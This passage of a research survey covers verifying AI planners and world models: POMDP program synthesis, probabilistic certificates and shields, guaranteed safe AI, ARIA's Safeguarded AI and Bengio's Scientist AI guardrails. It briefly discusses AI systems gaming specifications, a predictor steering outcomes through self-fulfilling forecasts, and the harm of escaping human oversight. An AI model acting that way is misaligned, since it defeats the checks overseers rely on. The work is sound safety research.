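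Coverage is a weak test of probabilities. If the tiger demonstrations include both correct and misleading roars, a function in which listening is right 60% of the time and one with the true value of 85% can both get full coverage. Yet the agent's decision about when to open a door depends on this probability. Curtis and colleagues tried measures that compare whole distributions, but these led to more overfitting and gave the language model less useful feedback. They acknowledge that coverage favours functions that are too broad.

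POMDP Coder matched or beat every baseline on the tiger problem, RockSample and five grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of the grid. Copying the demonstrated actions and building a model from counts both failed because the tasks had far more starting positions than the demonstrations covered. A language model that chose the actions itself often got stuck in loops. When POMDP Coder's agent did not keep learning after the demonstrations, it sometimes walked into lava because it hadn't learned that it was deadly.

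The researchers also had a Spot robot find and pick up an apple. In a small room the apple was always on one of three cabinets, and in a large lobby it was on one of five round tables among more than twenty pieces of furniture. From ten demonstrations in each place, the language model wrote a starting belief that put the apple only on the right type of furniture. The robot searched more efficiently with this belief than with a hand-written one that spread the apple's probability evenly over the area. With the hand-written belief, the robot still found the apple in all ten runs in the room and eight of ten in the lobby.

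POMDP Coder needs the true states after each episode, which are easy to record in a simulator but often not elsewhere. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. Their system, Pinductor, tracks beliefs with each candidate program and scores how closely the predicted observations match the recorded ones. They compared both systems with Qwen 3.6 Plus, the language model that wrote the programs, acting on its own. In the Block task, a gripper sorts six blocks into one stack and observes only the column it is at. The table shows how often each method succeeded in 30 episodes.

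| Task | Language model alone | POMDP Coder | Pinductor | True model, same planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners: find the goal | 23% | 80% | 83% | 93% |
| Lava: cross through a gap | 10% | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| Unlock: fetch a key, open a door | 0% | 70% | 53% | 100% |
| Four rooms | 10% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Block | 50% | 100% | 60% | 97% |
| Minesweeper, easy | 67% | 67% | 67% | 60% |

Gaps of ten points mean little with so few episodes, but the advantage over the language model alone is large on most tasks. Even when it could see the whole grid, the language model alone never won Lava or Unlock. Qwen 3.6 Plus dates from April 2026 and stronger models have appeared since, so current ones may well do better alone. The repair loop also matters, because agents written in a single request, with no repairs, won 8% of the time on Lava and 5% in the four rooms.

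These results answer much of the complaint about scale. A complete POMDP Coder run on Block cost about ten cents in language model calls. But a person still had to design the vocabulary and describe the task. When Six and colleagues replaced the description of Block with a neutral sentence, only one of ten programs was fully correct, and seven didn't run.

### Guessing what is in the cupboards

*Tru-POMDP* plans for a kitchen robot that gets a vague instruction and has to work out which objects the person wants, where they should go and where they are now. People wrote the rules of the world, and a language model supplies the robot's beliefs. The language model generates answers to these questions in turn, and the product of its confidence scores is the weight of each combined hypothesis. If the hypotheses that fit what the robot finds in a drawer hold less than 30% of the weight, the robot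 prompts the language model for new ones that fit everything seen so far. The language model also wrote a simple policy in code, which the planner uses to estimate how a plan would turn out beyond the steps it searches.

The test had 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, with up to 29 closed cupboards, drawers and appliances. When a task involved three or more unknown objects, language models that chose each action succeeded less than 20% of the time, and about 40% with more detailed instructions. Tru-POMDP did consistently better with the same model, GPT-4.1. Success dropped substantially when its planner used only the most likely hypothesis. Success was lowest when the language model received all the hypotheses and chose the action, which is good evidence for leaving that choice to a planner.

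If no hypothesis includes an object, the robot can't plan to fetch it, because the planner builds its list of actions from the hypotheses. This can do more harm than a wrong guess about a drawer, which the robot corrects when it opens the drawer.

### Writing a model of someone else

Inverse planning also relies on hand-written models. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, which uses a language model that can read images to write a PDDL model of the environment and a model of the agent's possible goals, beliefs and costs. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then infers what the agent wants or believes.

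The tests included 78 scenes of a student choosing a food truck, 47 of an astronaut crossing difficult terrain, and 110 mazes with keys and gems. Some mazes had unusual rules, such as keys that work more than once. The table shows how closely each method's answers correlated with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write its models.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | OpenAI o3 alone | LIRAS |
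|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: difficulty of terrain | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mazes: ordinary keys | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Mazes: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Mazes: keys for another colour | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Mazes: two players | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

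The inference engine clearly helped the small model. When Gemini received the finished models but had to answer without the engine, it did about as badly as before on the food-truck and astronaut tasks. The comparison with o3 is mixed because o3, which is now an old model, did about as well in roughly half the tests. The scores also measure agreement with people, who may be wrong about what the agent wants.

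*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to list hypotheses about what someone wants and to estimate how likely each action would be under each one. The method then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic. In the paper's test, someone walks past a Chinese restaurant until they can see that the Japanese one is closed, then returns to the Chinese one. The best explanation is that they prefer Japanese food and like Chinese second best. Out of 20 hypotheses, the method gave this one a probability of 48%. GPT-4o, the language model used in the method, gave it 1% when asked directly and 12% when asked to reason through the same steps in a single reply.

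This method is harder to test than LIRAS because no planner checks its action probabilities. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* also takes these probabilities from a large language model, but corrects them using smaller models trained on theory-of-mind tasks. The corrections grow as the hypotheses become more specific.

### Programs that fit the data and are wrong

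A program can be compared with the real rules case by case, at least in a small world. Six and colleagues did this for all 423,360 combinations of state and action in Block. Pinductor acted on a wrong program in 11 of 30 episodes and failed in all of them. It solved 95% of the episodes in which its program was correct.

All 11 programs wrongly made a gripper that moves past the end of the row reappear at the other end, when in the real task it stays where it is. The demonstrations came from a perfect solver that never pushed against the edge, so both rules fitted all 780 recorded steps. To the planner, moving one step left from the first column therefore looked like a shortcut to the third column, which is actually two steps to the right. In these episodes, 38% of the agent's actions changed nothing, compared with 6% for correct programs. Learning from these failures didn't reliably help.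 In three runs that began with a correct program, later repairs introduced the mistake, and only one had recovered by its last episode.

An equally obvious error did little harm in Lava. In half of Pinductor's runs, the final program did not let the agent enter lava, whereas in the real task the agent can enter it and doing so ends the episode. The planner avoids lava under either rule, so these runs scored 0.46 on average, close to the 0.51 for correct programs. An error matters if it makes a bad action look best, because planners search for the action that looks best.

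Error rates vary greatly between tasks. Among programs from a single request, Six and colleagues found 42 of 49 correct for Corners, 5 of 50 for Lava and none of 149 for Minesweeper. For Block they report 44 of 50 in one test and 18 of 50 in another, so its rate is uncertain. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), 43 of 48 machine-written programs let the agent walk through a wall, and the other five didn't represent the wall either.

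Passing an audit for correctness doesn't guarantee that a program will work well for planning. For the four rooms, 40 of 49 single-request programs passed the audit, yet agents using single-request programs won only 5% of the time. Six and colleagues blame the belief tracking and the planner, but agents that used both with the true model won 80% of the time. Differences in starting beliefs, which the audit didn't compare, seem a likelier cause. Curtis and colleagues' results support this explanation. For Unlock, their functions for the starting state covered 88% of the demonstrations available to the language model but only 24% of the hidden ones.

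### Testing where the planner goes

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured the problem in a small chess-like game with an added rule: after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A language model received the other rules and 40 random games, and had to write a program that reproduced every move. If a rule decides a random game with probability r, the chance that N random games never show it is

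(1 − r)ᴺ

which is 36% here. Nine of 20 programs passed the test, and in all nine cases no sampled game had shown the rule. Planners that used these programs won 35% of their games against a planner with the true rules, when an equal opponent would have won half.

More games make the test stricter, but they didn't help the language model find the rule. With 200 games, the chance of missing the rule falls to 0.6%, yet none of the 40 programs written by two sizes of GPT-5.4 included it. When the description stated the rule, the first program was correct. These results cover only one game and one family of models, and a stronger model might work the rule out.

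Aguilar Martín also proves that a wrong program can lower the planner's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, by at most the probability that the planner's search consults the program in a situation where the program is wrong. Until that happens, the planner makes the same moves it would make with the true rules. This is a reason to test programs in the situations that planners explore. In another game, a faulty program passed 2,000 random test games, but replacing one of them with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. *Mind-Studio* (2026) applies a similar idea to Atari games by comparing the futures that a program predicts during look-ahead with what happens in the real game.

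POMDP Coder and Pinductor have no step in which a person approves the program. A score based on recorded data judges it, and the language model that wrote it also repairs it. LIRAS requests new programs until one runs from start to finish, which doesn't show that it is right. A human reviewer could do better in some cases. In Python, the mistake in Block could be as small as this:

```
column = max(column − 1, 0)     # stops at the edge
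column = (column − 1) % 3       # reappears at the other end
```

A reviewer can find such a line quickly, but has no comparable place to look in the network that wrote it. The reviewer still has to know what the real gripper does. Testing against a trusted planner also requires the true rules of the game, which nobody has for a kitchen.

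## Checking a finished policy instead of trusting the search

A planner can search badly even when its inference engine is provably correct, but a checker can evaluate the policy it finds without trusting the search. Fixing the policy removes every choice from a POMDP and leaves an ordinary random process. The checker can then compute or bound the probability that this process reaches a bad state.

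### Three inequalities for a pump

The rattling pump example is small enough to check by hand. As before, a sound pump develops a fault on 10% of days, and faulty pumps rattle on 80% of days and sound ones on 20%. Suppose also that a pump that is faulty in the morning has a 5% chance of bursting that day. The operator's crude policy is to fit a new, sound pump overnight whenever the old one has rattled.

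| This morning | Sound tomorrow | Faulty tomorrow | Burst tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Faulty | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Burst | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A sound pump is faulty the next morning only if it develops a fault and stays quiet, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. To bound the risk of a burst within 30 days, we score a sound pump 0, a faulty pump 0.07 and a burst pump 1, then work out the average score one day later.

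- From sound, it is 0.02 × 0.07 = 0.0014, a rise of 0.0014.
- From faulty, it is 0.19 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0633, which is lower than 0.07.
- From burst, it stays at 1.

So the score never rises by more than 0.0014 a day on average. If the pump starts out sound, the average score after 30 days is at most 30 × 0.0014 = 0.042. No score is negative and a burst scores 1, so the probability of a burst is no higher than the average score, and therefore at most 4.2%. The exact probability is 3.4%.

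In general, a score V and a daily allowance c have to satisfy one inequality at each state s:

average of V(next state) ≤ V(s) + c

The probability of disaster within n steps is then at most V(start) + n × c. The scores are a certificate that anyone can check with a few sums. A bad choice of scores loosens the bound but never makes it false. For example, giving a faulty pump a score of 0.03 raises the bound to 77%.

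The operator can't see whether the pump is faulty, but the checker only needs the policy's response to a rattle, not the operator's beliefs. If the policy also depended on whether the pump rattled the day before, the checker would add that fact to the state. Policies that depend on exact beliefs are harder to check because there can be infinitely many beliefs.

### Model checkers and shields

Probabilistic model checkers automate this kind of calculation. Two well-known ones are PRISM and Storm. In PRISM, the user describes the process in a small modelling language and adds a requirement such as:

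```
P<=0.05 [ F<=30 "burst" ]
```

This means the probability of a burst within 30 steps is at most 5%. The tool builds the set of reachable states and computes the probability. If the user leaves the agent's choices open, the tool can also compute the highest and lowest probability that any policy could produce, provided the agent can observe the state. Under partial observation, the hardness results for POMDPs apply to computing these bounds, but not to checking one policy with a small memory.

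Such tools can handle models with tens of millions of states. The basic method stores at least one number per state, so the room with thirty toys would need more than 8 gigabytes, and ten more toys would raise that to more than 8 terabytes. Some models have a regular structure that allows much more compact storage, but a user can't assume that a given model will have one.

Checking can also happen while the agent runs. A shield compares each proposed action with a safety limit and substitutes another if the action fails the check. Suppose the operator's belief in a fault starts at 20% and rises to 61% when the pump rattles. The planner proposes to keep the pump. The probability of a burst the next day is then 0.61 × 5%, or about 3%, so a shield with a limit of 1% has the pump replaced. If the pump had been quiet instead, the belief would be 9% and the risk 0.4%, and the shield would let the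 pump run.

Looking one step ahead is often not enough. A car heading for a wall may be safe for the next second but already unable to stop. A better shield uses a precomputed table of the lowest risk still achievable after each action. Guardrails that estimate harm with a trained predictor intervene at the same point but have no such table.

Like the spaceship robot's rules, this shield acts on the belief, so it needs a correct inference engine. If the engine returned 10% instead of 61%, the shield would allow the pump to run.

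### Filling in a program's open choices

*Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) combines the search and the proof. It takes programs that contain both random choices and choices left open, and restricts the open choices so that the finished program provably meets a stated bound.

One example is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three curtains. The contestant picks a curtain, the host opens another one with nothing behind it, and the contestant may switch. The method works backwards through the program and computes the best achievable probability of winning, which is 2/3. It then fixes the second choice to "switch" but leaves the first open, because any curtain is equally good.

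The program makes the contestant commit to switching or staying before it places the prize. If the choice came after the placement, the strategy could use the prize's location to win every time, and the proof would be correct for that program too. Letting a choice depend on information the contestant doesn't have is the kind of mistake that memo is designed to reject.

The method automatically finds an optimal strategy for programs without loops. If a program has loops, someone has to supply an invariant, which assigns a number to each state much as the pump's scores do. In one version of Nim, two players take turns removing one, two or three tokens, and whoever takes the last token loses. Given a suitable invariant, the method derives the rule of leaving the opponent one more than a multiple of four tokens whenever possible. This strategy wins at least two-thirds of the time against an opponent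 who moves first and at random, for any starting number of tokens. But much of the difficulty remains because the method neither finds nor verifies the invariant.

Other programs act on the agent's own beliefs. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) gives the example of a robot looking for coffee. The robot is at position 0, thinks it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and knows the coffee is at 2. Its attempts to move one step east fail half the time without it noticing. Its coffee sensor gives a false alarm 10% of the time at position 1, but the robot believes the sensor is never wrong.

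Liu and Lakemeyer want to verify properties such as "within two steps, the robot is certain that it has reached the coffee with probability above 5%". If each action counts as a step, the robot moves in the first step and uses its sensor in the second. It becomes certain with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, which is exactly the threshold. Whenever it does, it is wrong, because one move can't take it past position 1. Like the spaceship robot's goal, a safety requirement should therefore usually refer to the true state.

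Even under quite restrictive conditions, no algorithm can verify every belief program, a result they call "strongly negative". They also identify a special case where verification is possible. An engineer who can choose how to write the robot's program can try to stay within such a case, so the negative result is less of an obstacle here than it would be for checking arbitrary code.

### Allowing for a wrong model

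Suppose faulty pumps actually rattle on only 40% of days. The policy then misses many more faults, and the probability of a burst within 30 days is 16%. The certificate for 4.2% is still correct, but only for the original model.

A more cautious certificate can cover both cases. If we give a faulty pump a score of 0.105 and allow a daily rise of 0.0063, the inequalities hold for every rattle rate from 40% to 80%. The resulting bound is 19%, which is much weaker than 4.2%, but it holds even if the rate changes from day to day within that range.

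Bovy and colleagues apply the same idea to planning problems, such as protecting an endangered bird, where experts disagree about the right model and nobody wants to say which is more likely to be right. Their method looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward. It treats the identity of the correct model as part of the hidden state and lets an imaginary opponent choose the starting belief.

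Unlike the cautious certificate, this approach assumes that the correct model stays the same throughout, so it need not prepare for an opponent who switches models every day. The algorithm builds on a planner that keeps lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value and searches until they are close. A small gap shows that the policy is nearly optimal for the given models, so a reader can check the quality of the search as well as the policy's safety. Bovy and colleagues ran the method on standard POMDP benchmarks extended to several models. They warn that the experts need to express rewards on the same scale, because otherwise an expert who uses large numbers can bias the policy.

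### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build safety for advanced AI on checks of this kind. The authors include Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Joshua Tenenbaum. Their proposal has three parts, each of which can be weak or strong:

| Part | For the pump | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Rates of faults, rattles and bursts | None | No model needed, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
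| Safety specification | At most a 5% risk of a burst in 30 days | None | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | The three inequalities | No quantitative guarantee | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. It produces a proof along with its output, and a small program checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people have to understand the checker but not the system or the proof.

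They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the long run is at Level 6, so the theorem about the Gibbs sampler would put the sampler there. Strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the verifier can output, after a finite time, how much it has not yet covered. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, such as the 4.2% for the pump, is at Level 9.

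Unlike a reward, the specification must be possible to satisfy completely. Once the risk of a burst is below 5%, the specification gives the system no reason to do anything more extreme. But the system may still have a reward to maximise within that limit, and it can gain by finding policies that satisfy the specification as written but not as intended.

The paper recommends using probabilistic programs as world models. Language models might write the programs and experts might audit them, though POMDP Coder and Pinductor don't include an expert audit.

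### What the critics dispute

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. An analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none has proved that its cars won't crash.

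Dickson also thinks the models needed for the most serious risks are far out of reach. Predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of a human body's life. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell.

This objection is stronger against some of the proposal's examples than others. A DNA synthesiser that provably can't make listed pathogens needs a reliable way to recognise them, not a simulated body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an agent that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence is below a limit. Dickson is right that nobody knows how to build a model for that. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification but objecting that many papers substantially over-claim.

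Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 97% for 30 steps but 37% for 1,000. The drop is a good reason to prefer short guarantees that need frequent renewal, which Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which is itself a claim about the world.

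People are especially hard to model, so the paper proposes specifying a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict people, but it can make the agent useless. For example, a car could hardly drive past pedestrians on the kerb if it had to be safe whatever they did. Engineers could rule out behaviour they consider too unlikely, but they would then be predicting people again.

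Another reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models are possible. It doesn't seem to follow that a verifier could have the model it needs, because that model must cover every way an action could do harm, while an attacker's only has to be good enough for one plan. People might also be unable to read the AI's model.

The paper's best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then monitor them. If a self-driving car meets conditions outside its model, a simpler backup controller can take over and bring it to a safe stop. This helps most when signs of trouble appear before any harm occurs.

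Specifications can also be hard to write. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is vague and that a measurable substitute may fail once a system optimises for it. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system where possible. For a car, a collision is much easier to define than correct recognition of every object.

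Certifying narrower properties is also more promising for language models. The 2026 PLDI keynote abstract *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* describes methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or attempts to provoke failures.

Even with a good model and specification, the proof may not describe the actual machine. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that every circuit matches the one in the proof, and that a user of an online chatbot can't inspect it at all. Supporters accept this point. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the built system among the factors that determine the quality of formal evidence.

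### The British programme

The largest test of these ideas among the report's sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder.

Dalrymple launched the programme and now advises it, and Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, directs it. The original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and supply chains, with a "gatekeeper" checking its output against a world model and a specification.

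The plan has changed considerably. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says the programme dropped its machine-learning strand because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that the £18 million set aside for that strand went to tools for modelling and proof, and concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

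The programme then shifted its applied work towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight projects that try to prove properties of widely used software and hardware. Some earlier work continues, including models of pharmaceutical supply chains based on interviews with more than 80 professionals. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

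ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not the difficulty of modelling the world. Still, the new focus is the area where world models are most accurate, because a program's code largely determines what it does. An American defence programme set a precedent by using formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on a crewed helicopter, where the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

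The theoretical work remains broader. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on supermartingale certificates, which include the pump's scores. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, and the pump's score becomes one if we subtract 0.0014 for each day that passes. In large systems, a neural network can learn the scores. When states are continuous, the checker can't test the inequality one state at a time and has to prove it for whole regions at once. Ammann expects checking a certificate to remain far easier than finding one.

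### When proofs become cheap

As of late 2026, AI systems write long computer-checked proofs, which removes much of the labour that made formal verification expensive. ARIA points out that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated method turned the network into Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition is easy to specify, however. If someone asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and an AI can prove that it does.

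Supporters and critics largely agree that the difficulty lies in modelling and specification, which come before the proof. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would solve these earlier problems. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme spends part of its money on tools that help people examine them.

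Proofs that take little compute can even make errors in the model more dangerous, through the optimiser's curse. Suppose a planner generates 1,000 policies that all have a true risk of 10%, and errors in the model shift the computed risks by independent amounts of typically 3 percentage points. About 48 of the policies will have a computed risk below 5%, so they will pass an exact check against a 5% limit. A planner that keeps generating policies until one passes will find one of these. A second model that has independent errors and wasn't used in the search would reject that policy about 95% of the time.

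AI can also help with models and specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. For the sorting program, one example with an empty output would expose the mistake. In the Block task, the same technique could have shown that two rules for the edge of the row conflict, but someone would still have had to push the gripper against the edge to learn which was right.

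## Scientist AI: a predictor with a safety argument and the agents built on it

Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, but he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that he doubts anyone can write a formula for harm in matters that involve people and society. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where he is scientific director, is developing a system called Scientist AI that would not need such a formula. It is a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. A researcher could use it to estimate how likely a drug is to work, and a guardrail could use it to estimate how likely an action is to injure someone. LawZero wants the network to have no goals of its own.

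### A network in place of an inference engine

The predictor is a learned network, not a probabilistic program, and nobody writes its model of the world or can read that model from its weights. But inference over programs defines the answers it aims for. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats each possible causal theory of the world as a program that computes every fact from other facts and random noise. Shorter programs have higher prior probabilities. Conditioning on the training data gives the posterior, and the correct answer to a question is the average of all the programs' answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

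No engine could carry out that calculation, so the network has to learn to approximate the result. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer suggests other statements that may be relevant. The network estimates how probable they are, and the system averages over the possibilities. The paper assumes that the network's answers converge to the correct ones with enough computation, so the system has no correctness proof like the one for the Gibbs sampler.

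### Claims and facts

Language models learn to continue text that people wrote for their own purposes, and Bengio thinks they pick up human drives such as self-preservation. LawZero would label the training data to prevent this. Most text becomes a record that someone said something, such as "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards". This record is true even though the claim is false. A separate format marks facts, which at first include only measurements, program outputs and proved theorems.

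When the network has to explain why someone said X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons. Suppose ten websites say that a supplement cures colds. The network assigns this claim a prior probability of 10%, and the probability that a website would make it is 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false. One website raises the probability that the claim is true to 14%. Ten independent websites would raise it to 87%, but if they all copied the same press release, it would stay at 14%. In either case, a network trained only to continue such pages would write that the supplement works.

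In politics or psychology there are few verified facts to learn from. Bengio expects that if the network fails to generalise to these subjects, it will be unsure. But the network could instead learn that "X is true" means roughly "experts say X" in politics and then answer confidently, which would be worse. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a misreading would explain the data less well, but they list this as an assumption that needs testing.

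### Training that ignores what answers cause

Predictions can change what they predict. Suppose the network publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is low, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If it is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both 10% and 99% are therefore accurate forecasts. But if training rewards the network for how its published forecasts turn out, it would unintentionally favour publishing 99%, and so causing a bank run, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict.

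Bengio blames reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. His alternative is consequence invariance, under which training may reward the network for explaining a fixed set of past data but may not reward, penalise or select a network for the effects of its answers. The network can still learn to predict consequences by answering questions such as "if the published figure were q, how likely would the bank be to fail?", which has one correct answer for each q. Separate code then chooses among the self-consistent figures using a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm.

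The formal definition requires a consequence-invariant predictor to give the same answers after any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor could therefore drive the marker to position 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the marker is below 10, and 25% when it is above. The definition rules this out because swapping left and right is one of these rearrangements. By symmetry, the forecast at position 0 has to be 50%, and any pull towards 10 needs an equal pull towards −10 on the other side of 0.

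The protection is incomplete because it still allows a pull towards 0, which mirroring leaves unchanged. The exact posterior provably has this mirror symmetry, but a partly trained network usually won't, so the paper requires only that training treat mirror-image networks alike.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

The theorem concerns a harm that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within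 a group. Then at every step of training:

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The three-line proof shows that the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the average over all groups is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and rules out nothing. According to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the safety argument depends on the arguments that both are small.

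The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. One flaw, such as treating any polite message as safe, could produce all 10,000. If one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, R would be at least 0.001.

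Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. The theorem requires more than this, because R refers to random networks whose loss happens to be as low as the trained network's. Late in training that loss is low, so these random networks would be excellent predictors, and the incompetence of an ordinary random network is no evidence about how they would behave.

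The argument for C is that no training signal favours dangerous predictors, so training could produce them only by accident. This is plausible, but how large such an accident could be is an empirical question.

### Assumptions, tests and scope

| Assumption | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| "X is true" keeps its intended meaning in every subject | Ask the same question in both formats, in paraphrase and in translation, and look for contradictions |
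| The best explanations of what people say involve facts about the world | Inspect the Explainer's suggestions |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar losses |
| Training does not favour them | Check whether anything the training algorithm responds to can identify a stand-in for the dangerous group |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Check for each use |
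| Nobody rigged the data or the prior, and the data reveal the relevant hazards | None; outside the paper's scope |

A search would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare if it found many, but would not establish the claim if it found none. The fifth assumption is harder to meet than it looks because small risks accumulate. If each answer multiplies the odds of harm by 1.01, a guardrail may allow each one, but 1,000 answers together multiply the odds by about 21,000.

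The paper contains no experiments, and it specifies what data labelling must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. In April, Bengio planned to train models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch and to fine-tune larger existing ones. Fine-tuning takes much less computing power, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the guarantee assumes that training starts from random weights.

The safety argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the argument does not by itself cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

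### A guardrail that trusts the most cautious theory

The simplest way to use the predictor in an agent is as a guardrail. It would check each action that another AI system proposes, as the shield did for the pump, but the estimate of harm would come from the network.

Averaging over theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts a 0.1% risk of harm from an action, while another has a probability of 10% and predicts a 30% risk. The average risk is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit allows the action, even though the risk is 30% if the less likely theory is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose instead using the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts.

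The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always counts as plausible. In that case, the true risk is never higher than the guardrail's estimate.

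The proof resembles the one for the pump. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior, which is enough for the theory to stay on the list.

The guarantee requires a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00005, so a theory with a probability of one in 20,000 can still block an action. If the true theory's prior is one in a billion, a theory with a probability of one in 20 billion can block an action, and almost any action looks harmful under some theory that improbable.

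The researchers tested this with a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high, so that reward and safety conflict. The payouts followed one of 1,024 possible rules. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average. Even a guardrail that knew the true rule often let the agent die when the limit was a 10% risk per action, because taking 25 actions at that risk gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

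Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave open how to limit this excess caution, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how to stop an agent from learning where the estimates are wrong.

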